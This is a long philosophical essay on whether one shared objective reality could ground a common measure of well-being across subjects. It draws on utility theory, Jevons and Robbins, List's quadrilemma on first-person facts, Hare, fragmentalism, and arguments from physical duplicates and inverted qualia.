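# Whether a shared objective reality can ground a common measure of value across subjects of experience

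## What would a common measure of value have to be?

An interpersonal comparison of well-being is a judgement that one subject is better off than another, or would gain more from some change than another would lose. Parents, doctors and tax authorities routinely make such judgements. Many people assume that these judgements can be true or false, because everyone lives in the same physical world and Ann's headache is as real a part of it as Ben's. If so, the world might provide a common measure of value, meaning a single scale for the good and bad in every life. Economists and philosophers have argued about this since the nineteenth century.

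The assumption is really a chain of four claims:

1. All subjects and all their experiences belong to one objective reality.
2. That reality includes facts about how one subject's experiences compare with another's.
3. People can find out those facts, at least roughly.
4. The facts they can find out are enough to add up well-being across subjects.

Someone can accept this list down to any point and reject the next claim. Sharing one world does not guarantee comparative facts. In special relativity, there may be no fact about which of two distant events in the same universe came first, and perhaps there is likewise no fact about whether Ann's pain is more intense than Ben's. Or the facts may exist but be impossible to know. Or people may know some comparative facts but not the ones they need. They might know that Ann is better off than Ben, for instance, but not whether some change would help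 her more than it would hurt him.

It is easy to overlook the difference between a comparison that has no answer and one whose answer we don't know, because the same mathematics can describe both. In *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, Pivato (2009) builds a ranking of people's conditions that leaves many pairs unranked, and he offers two interpretations that both fit the formal model. There may be a true and complete ranking that we know only in part, or there may be nothing more to know, in which case it is meaningless to ask who is better off in an unranked pair.

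### Well-being and its theories

A being is a subject of experience if there is something it is like to be that being. A dog very probably is one, and a stone presumably is not. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is to the subject who has it. Well-being is the wider notion of how well a life or a moment goes for the subject who lives it. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) defines it as what is intrinsically good for someone, unlike wealth, which is good only for what it brings.

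A common measure of value would have to measure what is good for a subject, which is different from what is good in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but is not good for the painting. The measure would also have to allow negative values, since well-being can be negative, as it is for someone in terrible and unending agony. Comparisons would have to specify a period of time, because one person may have a worse afternoon than another but a better life overall.

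Philosophers disagree about what well-being consists in. Most sort the answers using Derek Parfit's 1984 scheme, which *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* describes and criticises. Hedonists think a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and not pain. Desire theorists think it goes well to the extent that the person's desires are fulfilled. Objective list theorists think that certain things, such as friendship or knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want them.

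The choice of theory changes what anyone would have to compare. Jeremy Bentham, an early utilitarian and a hedonist, thought the value of a pleasure depends mainly on its duration and intensity. One clock can time two people's headaches, but their intensity is harder to compare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a choice between eighty years of fulfilling human life and the life of a barely sentient oyster, faintly pleasant and as long as you like. On Bentham's view, a long enough oyster life must be better, which presupposes that some amount of oyster pleasure equals a given amount of human pleasure. John Stuart Mill thought some pleasures more valuable than any amount of certain others. If he was right, a single additive scale fails even within one person's life.

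A desire theory seems to make the comparison easier. An economist could treat everyone as equally well off when they get what they most prefer, and equally badly off when they get what they least prefer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* reports the objection that, because some tastes cost more to satisfy than others, it is not obviously fair to count a modest eater with cheap food as the equal of someone whom only caviar will satisfy. Objective goods are more public than preferences, since anyone can check whether Ann is healthy or has friends. But someone must still weigh health against friendship in one index, and Pivato asks what could justify using the same index for two people with wildly different aims in life.

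### Utility functions and rescaling

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes to represent one subject's preferences or well-being. Part of the dispute arises because the word "utility" has changed its meaning. Ng's 2024 essay *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* traces it from usefulness, through satisfaction, to the sense modern economists usually use, in which a higher number means only that the person prefers that outcome. Such numbers are ordinal, so 3, 2, 1 and 100, 2, 1 represent the same ranking of three outcomes. Cardinal numbers also show whether the step from the worst outcome to the middle one is larger than the step from the middle one to the best.

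Even cardinal numbers leave something open. Take Ann's utility function W, multiply it by any positive number a, and add any constant b. The result, aW + b, represents her preferences exactly as well as W did. Mathematicians call this a positive affine transformation, and a weather forecaster performs one when turning Celsius into Fahrenheit (multiply by 1.8, add 32). Ratios of differences survive it. The ratio

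(W(x) − W(y)) / (W(y) − W(z))

comes out the same before and after, because b drops out of each difference and a drops out of the ratio. So it makes sense for Ann to report that moving from y to x would do her twice as much good as moving from z to y. Now put a gain of Ann's on top and a gain of Ben's underneath. Ann's function has its own multiplier and so does Ben's, the two no longer cancel, and by choosing them suitably one can make the ratio any positive number at all.

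A small case shows the damage to a sum. Ann prefers option A and Ben prefers option B.

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.6 |
| Total | 1 | 0.6 |
| Ben, numbers doubled | 0 | 1.2 |
| Total with Ben doubled | 1 | 1.2 |

With the original numbers, A has the higher total. Doubling Ben's numbers gives B the higher total without changing anything about Ben, who still prefers B and would make the same choices as before. If we multiply Ben's numbers by k, B has the higher total whenever 0.6k is greater than 1, or k is above 5/3. For the total to mean something, there must be a reason to choose one value of k over another.

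Adding a constant to one person's scores doesn't change which option has the higher total, but multiplying them can. If Ben gets ten extra points under both options, the totals become 11 and 10.6, so A still leads. However, the extra points do change who looks better off under option A. Ann looked better off when she had 1 and Ben had 0, and Ben looks better off now that he has 10.

This is why economists distinguish two kinds of comparability, for which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on social choice gives exact definitions. Level comparability means that it is meaningful to say that one subject is at least as well off in one situation as another subject is in some situation: W_Ann(x) ≥ W_Ben(y). Unit comparability means that it is meaningful to give the ratio of one subject's gain or loss to another's:

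(W_Ann(x₁) − W_Ann(y₁)) / (W_Ben(x₂) − W_Ben(y₂)) = λ, for some number λ.

Levels are comparable if any stretching or squeezing of the numbers must be the same for everybody. Units are comparable if everybody must share the multiplier a, though each person may have their own constant b.

Knowing levels is not enough for adding. Suppose we know the complete order of four positions, from best to worst: Ann under A, Ann under B, Ben under B, Ben under A. The numbers 10, 7, 2 and 1 fit that order, and the totals are 11 for A and 9 for B. The numbers 10, 7, 6 and 1 fit it equally well, and the totals are 11 for A and 13 for B. We know exactly who is worse off than whom in every case, and still cannot say which option contains more well-being. (We could follow a rule that looks only at the worst-off person, and choose B. Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen made a whole theory out of which rules need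 which information.)

A common measure for adding value across a fixed group of people has to be a set of exchange rates. For each pair of subjects, such as Ann and Ben, it must specify how many of Ben's units equal one of Ann's, but it need not set a common zero. For a shared reality to ground the measure, facts about that reality must determine the rates. An economist could also choose rates for convenience, but the resulting measure would have a different kind of authority.

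### Jevons, Robbins and the economists' habit

William Stanley Jevons, an early mathematical economist, described the free multiplier in words in 1871. In *The Theory of Political Economy*, he set out to treat economics as "a Calculus of Pleasure and Pain". He doubted that anyone would ever measure feelings directly, so he proposed to estimate them from people's decisions, as recorded in market prices, much as physicists estimate gravity from the swing of a pendulum. But this method only compares motives within one mind. In a passage quoted by Levy and Peart (2016), Jevons granted that one mind might be a thousand times more susceptible than another. If every feeling differed by the same ratio, nobody could ever detect the difference. Hence, he wrote, "no common denominator of feeling seems to be possible."

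This is the doubling of Ben's numbers again, with a thousand in place of two. The point about choices depends on the proviso about equal ratios. Given that proviso, a person who felt everything a thousand times as strongly would trade tea against sugar just as before.

 

Jevons's argument is about whether we can discover how different people's feelings compare. If one mind may be a thousand times more susceptible to feeling than another, then there is a fact about susceptibility that we could miss. He took people's choices to be the only evidence, and he thought economics could do without the comparison because a person's motives compete only with that person's other motives.

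In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), Lionel Robbins made the point into a rule about what economists may claim as scientists. He was attacking a popular argument for redistribution. According to that argument, the more of anything people have, the less they value a little more of it, so an extra pound is worth less to a rich man than to a poor man, and moving a pound from the first to the second raises total utility, provided that production does not suffer. Robbins thought the mistake was to draw a conclusion about two people's scales of value from a claim about one person's. When I buy bread, I weigh the loaf against the other things sixpence would buy. The theory of exchange requires an economist only to set my order of preferences beside the baker's, not to compare my satisfaction from the loaf with the baker's from the sixpence.

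If two observers disagree about whether A prefers n to m, Robbins argued, they can ask him or watch him choose. But if they disagree about how A's satisfaction from an income of £1,000 compares with B's from twice as much, A and B may each claim to have more satisfaction at the margin, and no further evidence will decide between them. Examining their bloodstreams "would be a test of blood, not satisfaction". If a man from another civilisation said that members of his caste got ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of lower castes, we could call the claim hateful, but we could not refute it. Robbins therefore called the comparison "essentially normative" and excluded it from pure science. He still thought it convenient to treat people as having equal capacities, and believed that modern societies run on any other assumption were unstable, so he objected only to presenting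 the assumption as a finding.

Robbins had good grounds for saying that none of his tests could settle the matter, but it does not follow that the comparison is a value judgement. A question can have a factual answer that nobody can now discover, such as what Julius Caesar ate on his tenth birthday. To conclude that the comparison is normative, Robbins also needed the premise that there is no fact to test, and the income example does not supply it. He noted that people at different times and places have made very different assumptions about who can enjoy what. He took this as evidence of convention, but people have disagreed just as widely about the age of the earth, which is a matter of fact.

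Robbins also argued that even if we could show that a policy increases total satisfaction, it would not follow that anyone ought to carry it out, because that conclusion also requires an ethical premise. This point holds even if comparisons of satisfaction between people are perfectly factual.

Robbins's later position was milder than his reputation suggests. *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, his 1938 reply to the economist Roy Harrod (reprinted in 1997), describes the practical implications of their differences as "very slender". According to an article on Mises Wire, an online magazine of the Austrian school of economics, the comment stops short of calling comparisons of utility between people meaningless.

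According to Ng, most economists since the 1930s have regarded comparisons of utility between people as impossible, or at least unscientific. Many relied instead on the Pareto principle, under which a change is an improvement if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Applying it doesn't require weighing one person's gains against another's losses. But it can't rank two policies when Xander does better under one and Yasmin under the other, which is the usual situation in politics. Pivato describes several ways around this problem. One is to let money stand in for utility, which favours the rich. Another is to assume as an axiom that utility is comparable, which leaves open how anyone could make the comparison.

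Ng thinks the habit is a mistake. Any one person would mind falling into boiling water far more than a harmless ant bite, probably many thousands of times more. He argues that most people will also agree that Ann's preference for avoiding the boiling water is at least a hundred times as strong as Ben's preference for avoiding the ant bite. Precise comparisons may be hard in practice, but that doesn't make them impossible in principle.

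The case is persuasive, but it assumes that Ben is not vastly more susceptible than Ann. Suppose that boiling water is ten thousand times as bad as the bite for each of them. If Ben were a thousand times as susceptible as Ann, her scalding would outweigh his bite by only ten to one. If he were a hundred thousand times as susceptible, his bite would be worse than her scalding. Nobody believes this of Ben, but nothing in his choices or Ann's rules it out. If anything does, it must be some other fact about them and the world they live in.

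## Do all subjects' experiences belong to one world?

Jevons and Robbins both assumed that Ann and Ben share a world, and worried about what anyone could find out in it. Christian List (2023), in *A quadrilemma for theories of consciousness*, argues that this assumption, which hardly seems to need a defence, conflicts with three other claims that look about as safe. If he is right, anyone who keeps it has to give up one of the others.

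### Four claims that cannot all be true

List, a philosopher at LMU Munich, states the claims roughly like this:

- First-person realism: for any conscious subject, there are first-person facts.
- Non-solipsism: more than one conscious subject is real.
- Non-fragmentation: the facts that hold in any one world can all hold together.
- One world: reality consists of one world, not of many.

First-person realism is the view that there are facts that hold from only one subject's perspective, as "I am in pain" holds from Ann's. Third-person facts, such as the fact that Ann is in pain, hold from every perspective. The case for first-person facts goes back to Thomas Nagel. In a 1965 passage that List quotes, Nagel imagines describing the entire world without words like "I". The description would cover every physical object and every person, with all their memories, thoughts and sensations, including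 Thomas Nagel's. It would still leave out which of those people I am. Nagel later called this way of describing things the view from nowhere.

Now let X be everything Ann is experiencing at this moment, and let Y be everything Ben is experiencing. The argument runs as follows.

1. Ann and Ben are both real subjects (non-solipsism).
2. Each of them has first-person facts (first-person realism). From where Ann stands, it is a fact that I am in state X. From where Ben stands, it is a fact that I am in state Y.
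3. No single subject could be in X and Y at once, so there is no perspective from which "I am in state X and I am in state Y" is true.
4. The two first-person facts therefore cannot hold together.
5. If reality is a single world, that world contains both facts and is incoherent, so non-fragmentation is false. If every world is coherent, the two facts must hold in different worlds, so "one world" is false.

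Step 3 depends on X and Y being complete states. List sees a computer screen and also sees his desk, and these two facts are compatible because both hold from his perspective. A headache and a toothache are also compatible, since one person can have both. The states must also be particular occurrences, Ann's and Ben's, and not types of experience that two people might share. The incompatibility would therefore arise even if Ann's and Ben's pains matched exactly.

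Any three of the claims are consistent, so dropping any one removes the contradiction. Any three can also serve as premises against the fourth. A physicalist can argue that because there is one coherent world with many subjects, there are no first-person facts, and this argument is as valid as List's.

### Is "I am in pain" a further fact?

An anonymous referee objected to List that first-person facts may reduce to third-person ones. We could still believe in first-person facts, just as we can believe in chairs while thinking that facts about chairs reduce to facts about something else. When Ann says "I am in state X", the fact she reports may be the fact that Ann is in state X. That fact is compatible with the fact that Ben is in state Y, so the contradiction disappears.

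List replies that first-person facts can vary while third-person facts stay fixed, which would be impossible if the first-person facts reduced to the third-person ones. When we shift from Ann's perspective to Ben's, "I am in state X" stops holding, while "Ann is in state X" still holds. In *The first-personal argument against physicalism*, List (2023) borrows an example from the philosopher David Lewis, in which an old dot-matrix printer has made a triangle out of dots. Nobody could turn the triangle into a circle without changing the dots, so philosophers say that the shape supervenes on the dots. List argues that first-person facts do not supervene on third-person facts.

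The objector can make a weaker demand. Perhaps a coherent world only has to contain facts such as that there is a perspective, Ann's, from which it is true to say "I am in state X". The corresponding fact about Ben is consistent with that one. List agrees, but he points out that such facts hold no matter who is looking, which makes them third-person facts. Someone could know all of them and still not know which perspective was her own. In *The many-worlds theory of consciousness*, List (2022) retells Lewis's story of two gods who know every proposition that is true at their world, though neither knows which of the two he is.

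List's reply seems right about what first-person facts would have to be like, but it doesn't show that there are any. When it is raining in London and dry in Madrid, "it is raining here" is true in one city and false in the other, but nobody concludes that the cities belong to different worlds. The obvious explanation is that "here" refers to different places, and a critic can say the same about "I". List accepts the parallel but concludes that even the fact that I am in Munich holds only at a world together with some perspective on it. He also grants that people who remain unconvinced are rejecting first-person realism, which is one of the ways out of the quadrilemma. The quadrilemma therefore does not refute the shared-world assumption, but anyone who keeps one coherent world with many subjects in it must deny that Nagel's description left out a fact.

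The fact that I am Ann settles whose pain I am going to feel, but not whether Ann's pain is worse than Ben's, and an impartial judge comparing the two pains doesn't need it. If "I am in state X" adds only the speaker's identity to "Ann is in state X", the dispute over whether first-person facts belong to one world doesn't affect comparisons of value between subjects. It threatens those comparisons only if the first-person fact also includes how the state feels, so that "Ann is in pain", said by someone else, leaves out how much it hurts.

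The first-person realists tend to hold the stronger view. List argues that a subject's perspective is much more than a pointer to a person or a place, because it has to fix everything the subject experiences. But he is writing about metaphysics and does not discuss comparing one person's pains with another's. Except where philosophers make ethical claims themselves, as Hare does, the consequences for comparison are inferences from their views.

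### Denying first-person facts

Most analytic philosophers of mind avoid the problem this way, whether or not they put it in these terms. In a survey of professional philosophers that List cites, 51.9 per cent described themselves as physicalists and 32.1 per cent as non-physicalists. Physicalists think that the physical facts, which are third-personal, determine all other facts.

More surprisingly, some dualists are on the same side. David Chalmers, the best-known contemporary dualist, believes the world contains phenomenal properties, the felt qualities of experience, in addition to physical ones. But he puts both kinds in a single world, where an all-knowing outsider could record who has which. List expects Chalmers would readily give up first-person facts and say that "I" and "Ann" are two ways of representing one fact. Nagel is harder to place because he seems committed both to irreducible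 first-person facts and to a fairly mainstream picture of the world. Given the quadrilemma, he would have to choose between them.

Denying first-person facts leaves a question that no fact can answer. The philosopher Benj Hellie asks why, of all subjects, this one's pains are the "live" ones. People who deny first-person facts must reply that Hellie's pains are live for Hellie and Chalmers's for Chalmers, and that there is nothing more to know. Many philosophers find this reply acceptable.

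Comparing two people's pains has the best chance of working if all experiences belong to one world, because both pains and any relation between them can then be part of one coherent inventory. But that doesn't show that such a relation exists. Two people's heights are comparable because height is a single quantity that both people have, and a believer in one world still has to show that the same is true of pain intensity. A dualist can look for this quantity among the phenomenal properties, while a physicalist must derive it from the physical facts, and whether those facts fix intensity is a separate question.

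### Facts relative to a subject

The quadrilemma rests on an assumption that List did not at first state as a separate claim. In *Consciousness, Quantum Mechanics, and the Limits of Scientific Objectivism*, DeBrota and List (2026) call it non-relationalism, the claim that the facts that make up reality hold absolutely and not merely relative to something. In their example, "carbon dioxide contains two oxygen atoms" is true without reference to anything else, but "carbon dioxide contains more oxygen atoms" is incomplete without a comparison, since it contains more than carbon monoxide and fewer than carbon trioxide.

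Someone could treat "I am in pain" as incomplete in the same way. It would hold relative to Ann but not Ben, just as "more oxygen atoms" holds relative to one gas but not another. There would then be no contradiction, and the world would remain single and coherent. DeBrota and List compare the result to a look-up table that records what holds relative to whom.

They doubt that this accounts for first-person facts. The table has a row for Ann and a row for Ben, but it does not settle which row is mine, so the relationalist has in effect denied first-person realism. They also quote an objection from the metaphysician Kit Fine, who asks what the facts are relative to. One answer is a self that stands outside the world and to which the world appears, but Fine finds this "barely intelligible". A relationalist might instead say that the facts hold relative to ordinary people, such as Ann. That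 is intelligible, but it makes the view hard to distinguish from the everyday belief that Ann is in pain and Ben is not.

The look-up table is about as convenient as the single inventory for comparing pains, since anyone can consult Ann's row and then Ben's. But the entries may not be in the same units.

DeBrota and List have another reason, from physics, for taking departures from the usual picture seriously. Suppose a device sends two specially prepared particles in opposite directions, and two distant experimenters each choose what to measure. In 1964, John Bell proved that quantum mechanics predicts stronger correlations between their results than three assumptions jointly allow. The first, locality, is that given the underlying state of the particles, the result in one place is independent of choices and results far away. The second, measurement independence, is that the experimenters'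 choices are independent of each other and of the particles. The third, realism, is that the results correspond to objective facts with well-defined probabilities.

In *A Heptalemma for Quantum Mechanics* (2025), DeBrota and List break Bell's realism into four theses: measurement realism (which says only that results correspond to facts of some kind), non-relationalism, non-fragmentation and one world. If quantum mechanics is correct, these four can't all be true together with locality, measurement independence and the existence of more than one observer. A physicist who keeps measurement realism and the latter three theses must therefore give up non-relationalism, non-fragmentation or one world, the same three theses that first-person facts call into question. Carlo Rovelli's relational quantum mechanics, for instance, gives up non-relationalism.

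This parallel lends only slight support to subject-relative facts about pain. Physicists can give up locality instead, as those who favour the de Broglie–Bohm interpretation do. Rovelli's facts hold relative to any physical system, conscious or not, so even if he is right, his view would not show that some facts hold relative to subjects in particular. DeBrota and List claim only that the two puzzles have a similar structure, and they deny that either is the key to solving the other.

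### Hare's privileged subject

Caspar Hare, a philosopher at MIT, keeps first-person facts in a single coherent world by making one subject special. He modelled his view, egocentric presentism, on a theory of time on which one moment is present absolutely, not just relative to itself. Similarly, Hare thinks that exactly one subject's experiences are present. Of a case in which he and another man are both in pain, he writes, "Mine is present and his is absent," in a passage that List quotes. He means that his own pain is present absolutely, not that each pain is present to its owner.

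List classes this as a form of solipsism, since Hare says that only one subject's world exists. But as Conitzer (2020) points out in *The Personalized A-Theory of Time and Perspective*, Hare intends a weak and subtle solipsism that does not deny that other people are conscious. On this view, Ben is in pain, but his pain lacks presence.

Hare readily acknowledges that his view has an odd consequence. Creatures lived and died for millions of years without any present experiences, and such experiences began only when Caspar Hare, an unexceptional creature, was born. Fine thinks it preposterous that one person's standpoint should be the standpoint of reality. Giovanni Merlo defends a milder relative of the view, on which one point of view is privileged in reality, but which one is privileged is itself a subjective matter.

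Unlike List, Hare connects his metaphysics to ethics. He describes his 2009 book, *On Myself, and Other, Less Important Subjects*, as about the metaphysics of the self, ethical egoism and identity through time. Tawara writes in *What is egocentric presentism?* that Hare defends the view by arguing that it shows why a bias towards ourselves is not irrational. MIT News reports that he believes we are correct to regard our own pleasures and pains as uniquely important among all those in the universe. His thought is presumably that when I would rather Ben had the headache than me, I am responding to a real difference between the two headaches, because only mine would be present.

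The view that one subject is privileged does not imply that anyone should be indifferent to others. Conitzer observes that philosophers who think the present moment is privileged still take an interest in other times, and someone who thinks one subject is privileged can likewise take an interest in other people.

Presence makes a common measure difficult, though, even if there are facts about how intense each pain is. Suppose Ann counts a unit of present pain as three times as important as a unit of absent pain, and Ben does the same. Some change would spare Ann 2 units of pain and cause Ben 3. Ann weighs a gain of 6 against a loss of 3 and approves. Ben weighs a gain of 2 against a loss of 9 and objects. They agree about both intensities but disagree about whose pain is present, and on Hare's view each must think the other mistaken. Any weight above one would give them different rates for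 trading Ann's pain against Ben's, and a common measure needs one rate for everybody. They could get a common measure by ignoring presence and adding up intensities, which would make the change worse by 1 unit. But that measure would leave out what Hare thinks makes one's own pains special.

### A world in fragments

Fine described another option in 2005, though he did not endorse first-person realism himself. If more than one person has first-person facts, then perhaps reality consists of fragments that are each coherent but contradict one another.

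Lipman (2023), in *Subjective Facts about Consciousness*, develops a view that leads in this direction, and he too begins with time. Suppose a sunflower is straight one day and bent some days later. On the first day it is straight, period, and it is a further fact that it is straight at that time. Lipman thinks subjects are standpoints in much the way moments are. When Ann looks at a red tulip, it appears red from her standpoint, and it also appears red, period. Her experience consists partly in both facts.

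Suppose that it hurts from Ann's standpoint and does not hurt from Ben's. If whatever holds from a standpoint also holds absolutely, then it hurts and it does not hurt. Lipman sees several ways to block this contradiction. One is to allow the inference only from one's own standpoint, which gives a picture like Hare's. Another is to allow it only for appearances, so that the world contains all the objective facts plus everything that appears to anyone. Lipman prefers to leave the inference unrestricted and accept something close to Fine's fragments.

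DeBrota and List think fragmentalism has a serious drawback. The usual tools for reasoning about possibility and probability assume that a world is coherent, so a fragmentalist would have to rebuild many of them.

A fragmented world doesn't obviously rule out comparing subjects' experiences. If Ann's pain throbs and Ben's stings, no single standpoint includes both sensations. But Lipman holds that when something is the case from one subject's standpoint, the fact that it is so from that standpoint is not itself subjective, and plausibly holds from everyone's. The facts that Ann's pain throbs from her standpoint and that Ben's stings from his would then hold from every standpoint, and a comparison could start from them.

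For Lipman, the facts that everybody shares do not convey what a pain is like. To represent what Lucy's experience is like, I must adopt her standpoint, which in his account means representing the appearance itself, with no mention of Lucy, and representing nothing that fails to hold for her. If Ann feels throbbing and Ben feels stinging, I adopt neither standpoint by representing both together, because the stinging does not hold for Ann and the throbbing does not hold for Ben. So, on his definitions, no one can represent both feelings in a single act of adopting a standpoint. At best I could adopt the two standpoints one after the other. This limits how we could grasp a comparison between the two experiences, but it doesn't show that there is no comparison to grasp.

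### Many subjective worlds

List himself tentatively prefers to give up "one world". In *The many-worlds theory of consciousness*, he represents each subject's world as an ordered pair ⟨w, p⟩, where w is a third-personal world, or everything that is the case regardless of perspective, and p is a perspective on w. A dot on a smartphone map would contain too little information to serve as p, because two quite different streams of experience might be compatible with the same dot.

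Ann's world and Ben's world have the same w but different p. List holds that both are real, though only one is present for each subject. He follows Lewis, who thought that all possible worlds are real but only one is actual. Hare seems to treat other people's subject worlds as something like fictions. DeBrota and List compare subject worlds to a library with one book for each subject, where all the books share the same objective chapters.

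List thinks the theory explains some things that the usual picture leaves mysterious. On this theory, nobody can step into another person's experience because that experience is in a different world, and a person's sensations belong together because they all hold at the same centred world. But the theory also implies that there are as many worlds as conscious subjects, and that a new world appears whenever a conscious being comes into existence, which List admits is counterintuitive.

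If Ann and Ben don't share a world, adding up their pains may seem hopeless, as if what moral philosophers call the separateness of persons were literally true. To test this, we can ask what holds from each perspective, using a for Ann's and b for Ben's.

| | Ann's world ⟨w, a⟩ | Ben's world ⟨w, b⟩ |
|---|---|---|
| Ann is in state X | true | true |
| Ben is in state Y | true | true |
| I am in state X | true | false |
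| I am in state Y | false | true |

The first two rows are the same in both columns, and would be the same in any third subject's world. So if X is a more painful state than Y, "Ann is in more pain than Ben" is true in every subject's world. On this reading, comparing pains requires only a shared w, not the full shared-world assumption.

List's own writings complicate this, however. In the quadrilemma paper, List treats "Christian is in conscious state X" as a third-person fact that holds for everybody. In the paper on many worlds, he says that the facts about other people's experiences are not located at my world, and that when I talk about those experiences I am referring to other worlds. He also says that no feature of a third-personal world could distinguish us from zombies, imaginary beings who match us physically and in behaviour but feel nothing. If w would be the same whether or not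 Ann felt anything, w does not contain the feel of her pain. The shared sentence "Ann is in pain" might then report only that Ann groans, avoids using her left hand and has certain brain activity. A comparison based on such facts would be open to Robbins's complaint about testing blood when the question was about satisfaction.

List does not draw this conclusion, and his framework offers a way to avoid it. We can compare Ann's pain in Ann's world with Ben's pain in Ben's world. We already make comparisons across worlds. When we say that the soup could have been hotter, we compare the soup in this world with the soup in a merely possible one. The comparison makes sense because temperature is the same quantity in both. List holds that Ann's world and Ben's world are both real, so both pains exist to be compared. The comparison also requires that intensity of pain be the same quantity in both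 worlds, which List's theory allows but does not imply.

Even then, somebody would have to work out what Ann's perspective is like from facts that others can observe. It matters here which pairs ⟨w, p⟩ are possible, and List suggests that a scientific theory of consciousness amounts to a claim about that. Francis Crick and Christof Koch proposed in 1990 that consciousness occurs in brains with a certain pattern of synchronised firing, and List reads this as a restriction on which perspectives can go with which third-personal worlds. He leaves open which laws are true.

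If the laws allow only one perspective for a brain in Ann's condition, then w and the laws together determine how Ann feels, and likewise how Ben feels. If the laws instead allow the same w to occur with either of two perspectives for Ann, and everything hurts a thousand times as much in one as in the other, then Jevons's thousandfold difference in susceptibility is possible again, and no fact in w could rule it out. A dualist who believes in one world faces the same two possibilities, because she also holds that laws link the brain to feelings.

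## Does one shared world settle how much each subject feels?

Physicalists and dualists can both accept the assumption that the laws and the physical facts about Ann leave only one way for her to feel. This assumption supports the best argument that sharing a world makes subjects' experiences comparable.

### The argument from duplicates

1. What a subject feels depends wholly on her physical state, so two subjects cannot differ in feeling without differing physically.
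2. Ann has a duplicate who matches her atom for atom.
3. So the duplicate's headache is exactly as intense as Ann's.

If the argument is sound, anyone who says that the duplicate's headache is ten times worse is factually mistaken, and a blood test extended to the rest of the body would measure satisfaction after all.

The argument also applies to experiences that differ in intensity. Suppose Ann's headache on Tuesday was twice as bad as her headache on Monday, and Ben's brain today is in exactly the state hers was in on Monday. Then Ben's headache is half as bad as Ann's was on Tuesday. We got this ratio between two people from a comparison within one life and a single match between lives.

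But nobody has a duplicate. Ben's brain differs from Ann's in size, wiring and chemistry, and her brain could not enter the state his is in without becoming a different brain. The first premise is that the same state brings the same feeling, which doesn't settle how feelings compare when the states differ. Similarly, if a poem's quality depends wholly on its words, two copies of a sonnet are equally good, but it doesn't follow that the sonnet is better than a particular epic, let alone 1.3 times as good.

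Let f be a function that takes each physical state to an intensity of feeling. The first premise requires f to give the same output for the same input, and countless functions do that. *Mind and Value*, a research agenda from the Global Priorities Institute, raises the question of whether the number of neurons an animal devotes to valence, or the fraction, is evidence of how intensely it can feel. A honey bee has about a million neurons and a human about 86 billion. Assuming bees feel anything, and that both species devote the same fraction to valence, a law based on the number could make the human range of intensity 86,000 times as wide as the bee's, while a law based on the fraction would make the two ranges equal. Both laws assign the same intensity to physical duplicates, so duplicates can't help us choose between them.

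We might try to compare Ann's pain with Ben's by imagining her brain changed into his in small steps. Suppose that changing a few cells never changes the intensity of a pain by more than 1 per cent. Near-duplicates must then feel nearly the same. But if it takes a thousand such changes to turn Ann's brain into Ben's, their pains could differ by a factor of 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, which is far more than the thousandfold difference Jevons imagined. The assumption therefore constrains comparisons between very similar brains but barely constrains any others.

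Comparing different brains therefore requires a further law that links physical states to intensity. If intensity is a single quantity that all feeling brains produce, such a law exists whether or not anyone ever finds it, and there is a true answer about how strongly Ann feels compared with Ben. If it isn't, there may be no answer except for physical duplicates and similar cases, even though the physical facts fix everything about how each of them feels. Both possibilities are compatible with a single world that has strict laws.

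The first premise is also open to doubt. Some philosophers think that experience depends partly on a subject's surroundings or history, and the Global Priorities Institute's agenda treats it as unsettled whether subjects who are physically identical internally can differ in what they experience. If they can, the argument covers only subjects whose brains and circumstances both match.

### Inverted colours and inverted pains

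John Locke described a case that challenges the premise in another way. In the version in *Inverted Qualia* (Byrne 2025), strawberries and ripe tomatoes give someone the kind of experience that grass and cucumbers actually produce, and vice versa. The philosopher Ross uses the names Nonvert and Invert for two people whose color experiences are inverted relative to each other. Both call tomatoes red and stop at red lights, and their experiences have the same causal relations to what they see, their other mental states and what they do.

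If such a pair is possible, functionalism about colour experience is false. Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, and here the role is the same while the experience differs. Whether the pair also threatens physicalism depends on their brains. If Nonvert and Invert are physical duplicates, feeling doesn't depend wholly on the physical, and even the comparison between Ann and her duplicate fails. If their brains do the same job in physically different ways, feeling can still depend wholly on the physical, but we can't infer an experience from its causal role.

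The case also requires colour experience to have an axis of symmetry, so that swapping the two sides leaves every relation between colours unchanged. PhilPapers' *The inverted spectrum* describes this as widely but not universally accepted. Human colour experience looks somewhat asymmetrical. For example, the most vivid yellow is much lighter than the most vivid blue, so someone who had them swapped should sooner or later say something odd. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inverted Qualia* point out that an inversion that is detectable in principle might have effects so subtle that we never discover it.

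The counterpart for valence is a person who touches a hot stove, feels something delightful, snatches her hand away, screams, and asks for painkillers. This is much harder to make sense of, because seeing red doesn't prompt any particular action, whereas pain is closely tied to avoidance. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) describes a functional account on which a subject's dispositions to behave are explained by how valenced states relate to perception, other internal states and the systems that produce action. Imperativists think an unpleasant experience is a kind of command to make something stop, and evaluativists think it represents something as bad. On either theory the delightful burn is a contradiction, because a state that commands the subject to get away from the stove, or represents the burn as bad, is for that reason unpleasant.

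Feeling and motivation partly separate in some real cases, but not nearly so far that someone flees from bliss. People with pain asymbolia, a rare result of brain damage, report that they feel pain but don't mind it. They seem to have lost both the unpleasantness and the urge to escape, which suggests that the two go together. In addiction, the craving for a drug can grow while the pleasure of taking it does not, so a person can want something without much enjoying it. William James noticed in 1890 that if feelings had no influence on behaviour, it would be a strange coincidence that burns hurt and food pleases. His point makes inverted valence improbable, but it is incoherent only if the tie to action is part of what unpleasantness is.

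The tie between pain and avoidance gives us good reason to reject multiplying a subject's valence by a negative number, such as the −1 that inverts Ben's. If zero is the point at which pursuit turns into avoidance, the tie also rules out adding a constant. But it doesn't rule out multiplying by any positive number, including the 1,000 in the case of Jevons's hypersensitive mind.

A strict functionalist will deny that Ben could have a hypersensitive double who behaves just as he does, because on this view anyone who plays all of Ben's causal roles must feel what Ben feels. That may be right, but Ann and Ben are neither functional nor physical duplicates, so the functionalist also needs a further law.

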